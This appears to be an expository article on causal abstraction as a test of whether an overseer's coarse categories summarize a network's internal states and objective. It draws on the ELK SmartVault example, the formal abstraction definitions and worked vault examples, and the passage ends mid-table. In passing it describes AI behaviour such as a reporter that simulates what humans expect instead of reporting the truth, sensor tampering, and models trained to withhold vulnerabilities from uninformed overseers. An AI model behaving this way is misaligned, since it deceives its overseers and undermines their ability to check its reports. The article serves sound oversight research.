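# Causal abstraction as a test of whether a coarse variable summarizes a network's finer states and carries its preferences

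## The gap between an overseer's categories and a network's internal states

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models of the same system, one detailed and one simple. Roughly, it holds when the simple model remains accurate even after someone changes part of the system. Researchers have applied the idea to weather patterns and human brains, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally.

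The overseer of an AI system, who may be a developer, an auditor or a user, describes the world in a few categories, such as whether a patient recovered or whether code is secure. A trained network may distinguish many more states than that. Preferences over the overseer's categories may then miss part of what the network pursues among those finer states. Causal abstraction gives a formal test of whether a category summarizes the finer states, and the test is precise enough to ask what follows if a category passes.

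A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The activations at a chosen place in the network, on a given input, are its internal state there. Training adjusts the network until its outputs score well, without anyone assigning meanings to the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

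### Goals that lose their definition

A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for more desirable states, so whoever writes one must first decide what the possible states are. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early paper on what happens when that list changes. De Blanc calls an agent's model of the world its ontology. A programmer who understands the ontology gives each state a utility. When the agent later replaces the ontology with a more accurate one, the old function is not defined on the new states.

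De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which the programmer defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent's model is replaced with a quantum one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. De Blanc rejects defining utility over the agent's sensor readings, which would avoid this problem because the readings remain defined under any model. His reason is that the programmer cares about the world, and an agent that values readings has a reason to manipulate its sensors.

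De Blanc proposes translating the new states into the old ones. Suppose *O*₀ is the old set of states, *O*₁ is the new one, and the utility function is *U*: *O*₀ → ℝ. If one can find a map φ: *O*₁ → *O*₀ that takes each new state to its old counterpart, then *U*∘φ is a utility function on the new states, giving each the utility of its counterpart. De Blanc lets φ return probabilities over old states. He chooses φ and a second map from old states to new ones so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state, taking an action in the other model and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as taking the action directly, and the predicted sensor readings should also match.

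He tried this on a corridor. The agent's first model has four locations in a row. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. The corridor turns out to have five locations. A simple search found a map that matches each new end with the same end in the old model, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle location almost evenly between the old second and third (0.503 and 0.496). Composing this map with the agent's utility function gives 1 for the right end and 0 elsewhere, as one would hope.

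The goal in this example is easy because both models clearly mark the right end. If the programmer had wanted the agent in the old second location, the same map would give the new middle location a utility of about 0.5, because of the corridor's symmetry rather than anyone's preferences. Any choice of map also has the limit that if φ sends two new states to the same old state, *U*∘φ gives them the same utility, however different they are. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

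The overseer's situation has the same form, except that neither the overseer nor the network needs to change its model. The overseer's categories correspond to *O*₀, and the network's internal states, called fine states here, correspond to *O*₁. An abstraction map is a function that assigns each fine state its value in the overseer's categories. A cell is the set of all fine states to which the map assigns the same value.

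### The diamond in the vault

The best-known version of the problem for modern machine learning comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that operates the SmartVault, a security system that protects a diamond with equipment too complicated for a person to operate. A learned predictor takes footage from the vault's camera and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and a search procedure picks actions based on their judgments.

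Some sequences of actions would replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The footage looks fine in both cases, but a predictor that gets it right has presumably represented the swap or the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues want to extract that information.

The natural first attempt is to add a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and train it on cases that people can easily label. Two different kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human categories, while a human simulator computes what a person would conclude from the predicted footage. Their answers differ only in the cases the overseer was worried about, where the footage is misleading.

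Direct translation needs an abstraction map. In one illustration, a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for what lies at each point in space. Checking the points one by one gives the person's value. Christiano and colleagues expect real mismatches to be less tidy. They worry most about cases where the predictor's categories are neither cleanly higher-level nor cleanly lower-level than ours, and where a person might not recognize them as concepts at all. The overseer's own categories can also contradict one another. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) use the title term for a contradiction among known concepts that arises because an unobserved concept links them.

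In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a partial answer to whether a suitable map exists. They consider two agents who make identical predictions about a pair of observations but explain them with different hidden variables, each of which accounts for everything the two observations have in common. The first agent can guarantee that its variable is a function of the second agent's if and only if either observation alone would suffice to determine the first agent's variable. Temperature is their standard case: two separated portions of a gas in equilibrium each reveal it, and are otherwise independent. So if an overseer could read a category off either of two separate pieces of evidence, and the theorem's other conditions also hold, the network's state determines the category, but the category may still leave out things about the state that matter.

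Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even when the feedback is perfect. Their proof assumes that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, so it leaves open the problem of mismatched categories. Researchers can now also study the elicitation problem experimentally. Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to withhold software vulnerabilities when the overseer appears not to know the answer, and to comply otherwise, so that researchers can test elicitation methods on them.

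If behaviour doesn't settle the question, the remaining evidence is inside the network. Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that when a model fails, we have no way to look at its activations and tell that something has gone wrong. Narrower questions about particular variables are more tractable than this general problem, provided they are asked in the right way.

### Why correlation is not enough

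The easiest way to look for a category inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the category from the activations. Barez and colleagues describe how this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information present in networks, but they caution that one has to think carefully about what follows from its presence. A probe shows that the activations and the category vary together, but the rest of the network may not use that information.

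Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that the activations from which a probe can read a variable are not always the ones that determine a network's answer. They studied a small vision network that counts shapes in simple images and keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of the image. In the final layers, a probe on a patch containing an object recovers the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count leaves the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe does poorly, but copying one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changes the answer from 1 to 2. The pattern held over 20 pairs of images, all for one network and one artificial task.

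In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the features a truthfulness probe relies on and those that most affect a language model's answers. They broke the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into 16,384 features. Of the 100 features with the most weight in the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer is most sensitive. Deleting features that appeared in both groups flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that only the probe relies on flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The difference persisted but shrank when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other half. Deleting shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and deleting probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

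Both experiments change the activations and observe the effects to test whether the network uses the information it contains. A causal model makes this procedure precise. In the definition Geiger and colleagues use, a causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes the variable's value from the others. In the simplest case, an intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, so the variable keeps the chosen value whatever the others do, and everything downstream responds to that value.

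A network is already a causal model in this sense, with activations as its variables and the computations of its layers as its mechanisms. This is the fine model. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and set every small variable in a network exactly, which they cannot do with weather or an economy. All the low-level causal facts are therefore in a sense already known, but they do not give anyone an understanding of the network. So the overseer proposes a much smaller causal model, the coarse model, built from the overseer's own categories. Each coarse variable takes one value for a whole cell of fine states. Causal abstraction holds between the two models when intervening on the fine model and then coarsening gives the same result as coarsening first and then making the corresponding intervention on the coarse model.

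### A vault with three states

In a simplified version of the vault example, the part of the network's state being studied takes one of three values: the vault holds the genuine diamond, holds a replica, or is empty. The network predicts whether the camera will show an object. It also has a value readout, a measurable output that stands for its objective, such as a value estimate, a reward score or the log odds of choosing one option over another. The overseer has one coarse variable with two values, "occupied" and "empty".

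| Network's state | Frequency on ordinary inputs | Camera prediction | Value readout | Overseer's coarse variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine diamond | 0.90 | object | 1 | occupied |
| Replica | 0.02 | object | 0.2 | occupied |
| Empty vault | 0.08 | no object | 0 | empty |

The abstraction map takes the first column to the last. It has two cells, one with the genuine diamond and the replica, and the other with only the empty vault.

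These frequencies also show that a good correlation can mean little. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether the diamond is genuine, and finds an activation that is high exactly when the camera prediction is "object". On ordinary inputs the activation is right 98% of the time (0.90 + 0.08), but it is wrong about every replica.

Value readouts exist outside toy examples, with some caveats. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the activations of the language model Qwen3-8B that tracks whether its current approach is likely to succeed. Pushing the activations up along this direction makes the model express more confidence and backtrack less, and pushing them down does the opposite. But raising the value of an option within the user's message did not make the model choose that option more often. The direction seems to measure confidence in a course of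 action more than how desirable an outcome is, so we need separate evidence that a given readout represents the objective. In the vault example, the table stipulates that it does.

Two states can also plausibly look alike from outside but differ in value. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) attached a positive or negative activation pattern to one of two meaningless "zones" in experiments on seven open-weight models, then stopped intervening. The hidden pattern shifted which zone a model later chose, even when all the visible text was identical.

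In the vault, the genuine diamond and the replica lead to the same camera prediction, and knowing that the vault is "occupied" is enough to get that prediction right. The readout is 1 for one and 0.2 for the other, but an overseer who states preferences over "occupied" and "empty" must give both the same number. If "occupied" passes the causal abstraction test, can preferences over "occupied" replace the network's own objective?

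## Stating the claim: exact causal abstraction

To say that "occupied" summarizes the network's state is too vague to test. An overseer who wants a claim that an experiment could refute has to write down the fine model, the coarse model, the abstraction map between them, and a list of interventions on the fine model with the coarse intervention that corresponds to each. Let *L* be the fine model, *H* the coarse model, τ the abstraction map and ω the rule that matches interventions. *L*(*i*) stands for the values that all the variables of *L* take after intervention *i*. The claim is that, for every intervention *i* on the list,

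τ(*L*(*i*)) = *H*(ω(*i*)).

On the left, the overseer intervenes on the network and then coarsens the result. On the right, the overseer coarsens the intervention first and then carries it out in the coarse model. Giving the network an input counts as an intervention because it sets the input variables, so the condition covers the network's ordinary behaviour as well as experiments on its internals. The claim is false if the two sides differ for even one intervention.

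Apart from notation, this is the condition Geiger and colleagues use for neural networks. They also define graded versions for claims that hold only approximately. How strict the exact condition is depends on which choices of τ, ω and the list are allowed, and closing the loopholes took several rounds of definitions.

### Closing the loopholes

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the condition in 2017 under the name exact transformation. In their models, background factors vary at random, so each intervention produces a probability distribution over outcomes. Translating the fine distribution must give the coarse one. Every coarse intervention on the list must have a fine counterpart, and if one fine intervention does everything that another does and more, the same must be true of their coarse counterparts.

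*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the definition with an election. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition, and the campaign for it can run either or both of two advertisements. The fine model has a variable for each vote. The coarse model has only the winner and the vote totals of three groups of 33 people, with everyone in a group responding to the advertisements in the same way. If the list contains only interventions on the advertisements, the coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one. If the list also contained making voter 3 vote yes, the coarse counterpart of that intervention would be unclear, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 members.

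The same paper shows that exact transformation is too permissive. Any two models, even ones with nothing in common, are exact transformations of each other if the only allowed intervention is doing nothing and each model's background factors have a single fixed value. Each model then has one possible outcome, and a map that sends everything to the other model's outcome satisfies the condition. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the condition to hold under every probability distribution over the fine model's background factors, which amounts to checking it separately for each value those factors can take.

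ω allows another loophole. Beckers and Halpern compare two models, each with two binary variables. In the first, one variable causes the other to take the same value, and in the second, the variables are unrelated. If the first model's list contains only interventions on the cause, and the second's contains only interventions that set both variables to the same value, then the variables end up equal in both models. Each model therefore passes as a transformation of the other. This works only because ω matches "set the first variable" with "set both variables", even though τ leaves every state unchanged.

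Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. A fine intervention corresponds to a coarse one if τ maps the fine states it leaves possible onto exactly the coarse states that the coarse one leaves possible. A fine intervention with no coarse counterpart can't be on the list. They also require τ to reach every coarse state, so that the coarse model can't contain detail that the fine model lacks. We think deriving ω is the most important of these steps for an overseer, because nobody can then rescue a failed claim by deciding afterwards that the experiment corresponded to a different coarse intervention.

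They call a relation that meets these requirements an abstraction. It's a strong abstraction if every intervention on the coarse model also has a counterpart in the fine one. Overlapping categories can fail this requirement. In a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, the upper half and the left half share a quarter of the grid, so their counts of black pixels can differ by at most 2,500. No intervention on the pixels corresponds to setting one count while leaving the other free. An overseer whose categories overlap in this way can only intervene on them together.

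The strictest definition in the paper is constructive abstraction, which also requires each coarse variable to have its own group of fine variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) restates the whole family of definitions in one mathematical language. It describes exact transformation as perhaps the weakest of them, and constructive abstraction as perhaps the paradigmatic one and particularly useful for AI models.

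In the 2025 version of their paper, Geiger and colleagues adapted the definition to the way networks store information. The earlier definitions only allow interventions that set whole variables. In a network, a concept is typically spread across many activations that also encode parts of other concepts, so setting those activations would disturb the other concepts too. Geiger and colleagues allow an intervention to modify what a mechanism computes instead of replacing it. One of their examples fixes a single digit of a number. Setting the tens digit to 5 turns 372 into 352 and 418 into 458, so the result depends on the old value and the other digits stay the same.

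Not every modification of this kind behaves like an ordinary intervention, so they single out families that share two properties with ordinary interventions. Interventions on different features give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on the same feature overrides an earlier one. A family with both properties works exactly like ordinary interventions on a redescribed set of variables (the digits, in the example), and the commuting condition applies unchanged.

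Beckers and Halpern require τ to give every fine state a coarse value, whereas Geiger and colleagues let it leave some states out. This is convenient for activations that no input would produce, but the claim then doesn't cover them.

### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

A constructive abstraction divides the fine variables into non-overlapping clusters, one for each coarse variable, plus a leftover cluster that the coarse model ignores. Each coarse variable has its own map, which computes its value from the joint state of its cluster, and τ consists of these maps together. Setting every variable in a coarse variable's cluster corresponds to setting the coarse variable to the value its map gives. In Geiger and colleagues' formulation, setting only some of the cluster's variables has no coarse counterpart.

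Geiger and colleagues prove that one can build any such arrangement from three operations. Marginalization drops variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Variable merge combines several variables into one, whose values are the combinations of the old values, so it loses no information by itself. Value merge replaces several values of a variable with one.

The overseer's "occupied" is a value merge because it puts the genuine diamond and the replica into one cell. Merging values is not wrong in itself. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that crimson caused the peck would be misleading, because scarlet would have caused it too. "Red" is the better variable because the bird reacts to all shades of red alike.

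Their worked example of the three operations is a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. It has three intermediate variables, which use the function ReLU (it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0):

- *Y*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *Y*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)
- *Y*₃ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

The output is *Z* = ½(*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + *Y*₃). On the input (3, 1) the intermediate values are 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3.

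Marginalization drops *Y*₃, which is the sum of the inputs, so the output becomes ½(*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + *x*₁ + *x*₂). Variable merge then combines *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ into a single variable *Y*\*, whose value is the pair. Finally, value merge reduces the pair to 1 if its first number is positive and to 0 otherwise. (The paper prints this condition as "at least zero", but every output of ReLU meets that, so the inequality has to be strict.) *Y*\* then records only whether *x*₁ is the larger number, and the coarse model outputs *x*₁ when *Y*\* is 1 and *x*₂ when it is 0. A person would probably also describe the task as finding out which number is larger and then reporting it.

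### What the list of interventions leaves out

The coarse model gives the right output for every input. Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction of the network, but the condition fails once the list includes interventions on the intermediate variables. On the input (3, 1), the pair (*Y*₁, *Y*₂) is (2, 0). Replacing it with (7, 0), the pair the network computes on the input (9, 2), raises the network's output to ½(7 + 0 + 4) = 5.5. In the coarse model, *Y*\* is still 1, so the output is still 3.

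The reverse mismatch also occurs. Replacing the pair with (0, 2), which comes from the input (1, 3), leaves the network's output at 3. In the coarse model, *Y*\* switches to 0 and the output drops to 1. The network adds the size of the gap to the sum and halves the result, rather than determining which number is larger and then selecting it. The model with the pair intact passes both checks, so the value merge is the step that fails.

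A list that contains only interventions on the inputs therefore tests only whether the two models give the same answers, and two quite different procedures can pass that test. The claim has to include the list because "*Y*\* summarizes the pair" is true for interventions on the inputs but false for interventions on the pair.

Restricting the list of interventions can still be legitimate. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity, height and mass in the fine model, and by its kinetic and potential energy in the coarse one. Setting only the mass still allows every combination of energies, because velocity and height can vary, so the derived ω maps this intervention to doing nothing. But changing the mass of an object with a given velocity and height does change its energies, so the condition fails. If the list contains only doing nothing and setting all three quantities at once,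 the condition holds. Beckers and Halpern consider the result a sensible and useful abstraction, though it doesn't cover interventions on mass alone.

For networks, the main practical restriction is on which internal states to try. Constructive abstraction covers every state a cluster could take, including combinations of activations that never occur. Lorenz and Tull define a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, for cases where checking all of these is infeasible. They show that it is the constructive condition restricted to states the network produces on some input. The larger-number model fails even this version, since both replacement pairs came from real inputs.

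### The vault claim, written out

The vault example is small enough to check completely. The fine model consists of the input, the network's state (genuine diamond, replica or empty vault) and the camera prediction, which is the only output. The coarse model has the same input and camera prediction, but replaces the network's state with the overseer's variable, which is either "occupied" or "empty". It computes that variable by applying the abstraction map to the state the network would compute. It then predicts "object" if the value is "occupied" and "no object" if it is "empty". The list contains every input and every way of setting the network's state.

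| Set the network's state to | Network's camera prediction | Corresponding coarse intervention | Coarse model's camera prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine diamond | object | set to "occupied" | object |
| Replica | object | set to "occupied" | object |
| Empty vault | no object | set to "empty" | no object |

The predictions agree in every row. They also agree when nobody sets the state, because the network then computes one of the same three states from its input and the coarse variable takes the matching value. They still agree when an intervention sets the camera prediction directly, because it sets the same value in both models. The condition therefore holds exactly, and "occupied" belongs to a constructive abstraction of the network.

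The frequencies of the three states did not affect this, because the replica has its own row and counts as much as the genuine diamond. The claim would have failed if the network had predicted a slightly duller object for the replica and the overseer had listed that as a separate prediction, because no single prediction for "occupied" could then have matched both of the first two rows.

The result also depends on which outputs the overseer included. The network also has a value readout, which this version of the claim marginalizes out.

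### When fine states in one cell have different effects

The vault claim holds because the genuine diamond and the replica have the same effect on the only output. The general requirement, called the abstract invariance condition, is that two fine states may share a coarse value only if they have the same coarse effects. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) states it for each mechanism *f* that produces the values of a cluster. If τ(*v*₁) = τ(*v*₂), then τ(*f*(*v*₁, *u*)) = τ(*f*(*v*₂, *u*)) for every setting *u* of the background factors. The effects may differ in fine detail, as long as τ maps them to the same coarse value.

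The larger-number model breaks this condition. The pairs (2, 0) and (7, 0) both become 1, but on the same input they lead to outputs of 3 and 5.5. No other coarse mechanism would help, because any output it gives for *Y*\* = 1 will be wrong for at least one of the pairs. An earlier version of the paper by Geiger and colleagues has a smaller example, in which *X* is 0 or 1 and *Y* equals *X* + 2. Merging both values of *X* into one leaves a coarse model that can't determine whether *Y* is 2 or 3.

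Xia and Bareinboim point out that people generally assume abstract invariance when they apply abstractions, although it is difficult to verify and likely to be false when someone compresses data without considering it. In their insurance example, insurers approve a claim with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and with probability 0.1 under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, so an analyst groups them as "cheap". The effect of choosing a cheap plan is then either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the plan, so the coarse model has no single correct answer.

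Xia and Bareinboim keep the category but redefine what it means to intervene on it. In a projected abstraction, setting a coarse variable means drawing a fine state at random from the corresponding cell. They recommend drawing the states in the proportions in which they ordinarily occur, given the variable's causes. Company 1 sells plan 1 to 40% of its customers and plan 2 to 10%, so a cheap plan from company 1 is plan 1 with probability 0.8. The probability of approval is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Company 2 has the opposite mix, which gives 0.26. Xia and Bareinboim give an algorithm that builds such a coarse model from any fine one. They prove that the coarse model agrees with the fine model on every question that can be stated in the coarse variables, provided that interventions are averaged in this way.

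The averaging has drawbacks. In the fine model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse model, the company must also affect approval directly, because it indicates which cheap plan a customer is likely to have. If the two companies are equally common, the overall effect of a cheap plan is 0.5, which is not the approval rate of any actual plan. The coarse effect also depends on the mix of plans within the category, so it would change if company 1 started selling mostly plan 2, even though neither plan had changed.

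For an overseer, this means a projected abstraction is accurate about a typical member of a cell, but it can't replace abstract invariance when something other than the ordinary process selects the member.

### From interventions in a model to actions in the world

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) raise a more basic difficulty in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Interventions are operations on a model, but people perform actions, so someone has to decide which actions count as which interventions. Depending on that decision, a fine model can be correct for every available action while a coarse version of it is wrong for some.

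Their example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. In a simplified fine model, LDL and HDL vary independently around 0, and the average heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. In ordinary data, the score rises by an average of ½ for each unit of total cholesterol. A coarse model with only the total and the score fits those data perfectly, and it predicts that raising average total cholesterol by 1 will raise the average score by ½. This is correct for an action that raises LDL and HDL by ½ each. An action that raises LDL alone by 1 also raises the total by 1, but it raises the average score by 2.

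A defender of the coarse model could reply that raising LDL alone isn't a proper intervention on total cholesterol, because it also changes how the score relates to the total. But Jørgensen and colleagues show that if an action counts as an intervention only when it has the effects the model predicts for that intervention, no experiment can refute any model that fits the ordinary data.

They also prove that this circularity is hard to avoid. Four plausible requirements together force it, at least for actions that change anything:

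- An action whose results match the model's prediction for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates dependencies which the model's causal graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

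Anyone who wants a refutable model has to give up at least one of these.

In another of their examples, a person can walk to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions give +1 and one gives −1, while on the right one gives +1 and two give −1. A coarse model that includes only the side predicts a ⅔ chance of +1 for going left. That is correct if the person picks among the left positions at random. But the nearest position on the left is the one that gives −1, so someone who goes left by the shortest route always gets −1. A preference for left based on the coarse model would therefore be right for someone who picks a left position at random and wrong for someone who takes the shortest route.

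Neither coarse model satisfies abstract invariance, because an LDL of 1 with an HDL of 0 gives the same total as the reverse, but the average scores are 2 and −1. If the list of interventions includes every way of setting the fine variables and τ determines ω, as Beckers and Halpern require, both models fail the test before anyone relies on them. So the argument doesn't show that an exact abstraction can fail for the interventions it covers. It applies fully to short lists and to averaged models such as projected abstractions, where the analyst has chosen one of many ways to carry out the coarse intervention.

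Inside a network, it is also fairly clear what a fine intervention is, since a researcher can overwrite an activation and read back the result. It is less clear for the methods developers use to change a model. Jørgensen and colleagues mention attempts to make a language model more honest, which might use reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI (training guided by a written set of principles) or some other procedure. People have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention. These procedures also change the network's weights, and therefore the mechanisms of the fine model, so researchers have to retest an abstraction that held exactly before the training.

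## When preferences over the coarse variable carry the network's objective

"Occupied" passed the causal abstraction test, but the claim left out the value readout. An overseer who wants to replace the network's objective with preferences over "occupied" and "empty" needs to know what the claim would have to include. We derived the conditions below, except where we name a source, and they require only elementary mathematics.

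Let *u*(*s*) be the value readout when the network is in fine state *s*, and let *v*(*c*) be the number the overseer assigns to coarse value *c*. The overseer's number for state *s* is then *v*(τ(*s*)), and the preference error is the gap between *u*(*s*) and *v*(τ(*s*)). For now, suppose that *u* represents the network's objective.

### Utilities that are constant on cells

The overseer can reproduce *u* exactly if and only if *u* is constant on every cell. *v* gives every state in a cell the same number, so if *v* matches *u* everywhere, *u* must do so too. Conversely, if *u* is constant on every cell, the overseer can assign each cell its value of *u*.

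De Blanc's translated utility function meets this condition whenever his map assigns each new state to a single old state. Nobody builds a trained network's objective from the overseer's categories, so the objective is not guaranteed to meet the condition, and in the vault example it doesn't.

Real models may also fail this test. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated language models' utilities from their stated choices between pairs of outcomes. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the estimates implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If those estimates reflect an objective, an overseer who counts lives saved without distinguishing nationality can't reproduce it.

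When *u* varies within a cell, the overseer can still limit its error by picking the midpoint between the cell's highest value, *M*, and its lowest, *m*. The worst-case error in that cell is then half of *M* − *m*. No other number has a smaller worst-case error, because any number's distances from *M* and *m* add up to at least *M* − *m*, so one of them is at least half of that. The smallest achievable worst-case error across all cells is therefore half the widest range within any cell.

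In the vault, the readout for "occupied" ranges from 0.2 for the replica to 1 for the genuine diamond. The overseer minimizes the worst-case error by assigning "occupied" a value of 0.6, which is off by 0.4 for both. "Empty" contains only one state, so it has no error. The size of an error is meaningful only relative to the scale of the readout, and here 0.4 is 40% of the difference in value between a genuine diamond and an empty vault.

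### What exact abstraction guarantees

Suppose the coarse model includes the value readout as an output, the abstraction map leaves the readout's number unchanged, and the interventions include setting the network to each fine state. If causal abstraction then holds exactly, *u* must be constant on every cell.

To see why, take two fine states *s*₁ and *s*₂ with the same coarse value. Because τ determines ω, setting the network to either state corresponds to the same coarse intervention. Given the same input, the coarse model produces one readout *r* under that intervention, so the commuting condition requires *u*(*s*₁) = *r* = *u*(*s*₂). This is Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition, applied to the mechanism that computes the readout.

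If the overseer adds the readout to the vault claim, the claim fails, because no coarse model can output both 1 and 0.2 for "occupied".

The guarantee covers only the interventions on the list. If the list omitted the replica, the claim would pass with the replica's value unchecked. The proof also holds the input fixed. Suppose the readout for any occupied vault were 1 by day and 0.5 by night. The claim could pass on every input, but no single number for "occupied" would be right, so the overseer's preferences would have to depend on the time of day as well.

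If the outputs include only behaviour such as the camera prediction, we can't infer anything about the objective from exact abstraction. We could change the replica's readout from 0.2 to 0.99, or to −50, without changing any camera prediction. The claim about the camera would still hold exactly, because the commuting condition doesn't constrain variables that the coarse model drops.

Behaviour can reveal more when the outputs include choices that depend on the objective. Suppose the network can keep the vault's contents or exchange them for something it values at 0.5, and it picks the option with the higher readout. It would keep the genuine diamond and exchange the replica. If the overseer lists this choice as an output, the claim about "occupied" fails. An exchange for something worth 0.1 would not reveal the difference, because the network would keep the contents in both cases. So the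 listed choices must include alternatives whose values fall between those of the states in a cell.

It is also unrealistic to require two readouts to match exactly, so the overseer can instead round the readout into bins of width *w* and list the bin as the output. If the claim then holds exactly, all values within a cell fall in one bin, and the overseer can keep the worst-case error to at most *w*/2, or 0.05 for bins of width 0.1. However, the claim fails if two almost equal values in the same cell fall on opposite sides of a bin boundary. Both results require agreement on every listed intervention, so a measured score below 100% supports a weaker conclusion.

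### Cell averages and fixed mixes

The network's actions usually have uncertain results, so an overseer may be satisfied with preferences that are right on average. Suppose option *a* leads to the cell *c* with probability *p*ₐ(*c*), and let *ū*ₐ(*c*) be the average of *u* over the states in that cell that the option leads to. The expected value of the option is

Σ *p*ₐ(*c*) *ū*ₐ(*c*),

where the sum runs over all cells. If the average within each cell is the same for every option, the overseer can use it as *v*(*c*). The coarse preferences then give every option its correct expected value, and so rank the options correctly. A fixed mix of fine states within each cell is enough for this, even when the states differ greatly in value.

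On ordinary inputs, the average value of "occupied" is (0.90 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.2) / 0.92, or about 0.983. An option that leaves the vault occupied 90% of the time, with the ordinary mix of diamonds and replicas, is worth 0.9 × 0.983 ≈ 0.884 by both the coarse and the fine calculation. A second option always leaves the vault occupied, but half the time with a replica. Its coarse value is 0.983, so the overseer would prefer it, although its true expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

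The overseer can therefore value "occupied" at either the average, 0.983, or the midpoint, 0.6. The average has a mean error of only about 0.034 on ordinary occupied vaults, but it is off by 0.783 for a replica. The midpoint is off by 0.4 for every state in the cell. We would use the average only with good reason to think the mix of states will stay the same, which is doubtful once something searches for options with a high coarse value. A projected abstraction would give the same average, so it has the same weakness.

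This guarantee also assumes that the network values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with gambles such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The gap between a gamble's estimated utility and the average utility of its outcomes was smaller in larger models. The same trend held when models had to infer the probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

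That second result is close to a cell average in a real model. "A Democrat wins" is a coarse outcome, each candidate's victory is a finer one, and the weights are the probabilities the model gives the candidates. The number could accurately predict how the model values a Democratic victory in general but poorly predict how it values a particular nominee's victory.

### Values, rankings and best choices

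An overseer may need only to rank states in different cells correctly, without knowing their exact values. *v* ranks them correctly if the cells' ranges of value do not overlap and *v* puts the cells in the same order as those ranges. The vault meets this condition because both occupied states are worth more than an empty vault. If the replica's readout were −0.2 instead of 0.2, the ranges would overlap, and preferring "occupied" to "empty" would be wrong whenever the vault held a replica.

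Ranking the cells correctly doesn't determine which option to choose within a cell. If the options are a guaranteed diamond and a guaranteed replica, the coarse preferences rank them equally, so a network that follows those preferences could pick the replica and lose 0.8. If the options are a guaranteed diamond and a guaranteed empty vault, even a badly wrong value such as *v*("occupied") = 0.1 leads to the best choice.

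With uncertain outcomes, the best choice can change even when the causal abstraction is exact and the coarse rewards are in the right order. Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, prove this for multi-armed bandits, which are decision problems where an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a random reward. Each action in their version is an intervention on a causal model. In one of their examples, the fine model has three possible rewards and the coarse model merges the lower two:

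| Fine reward | Coarse reward | Probability under action 0 | Probability under action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| **Expected fine reward** | | **1.115** | **1.10** |
| **Expected coarse reward** | | **0.40** | **0.45** |

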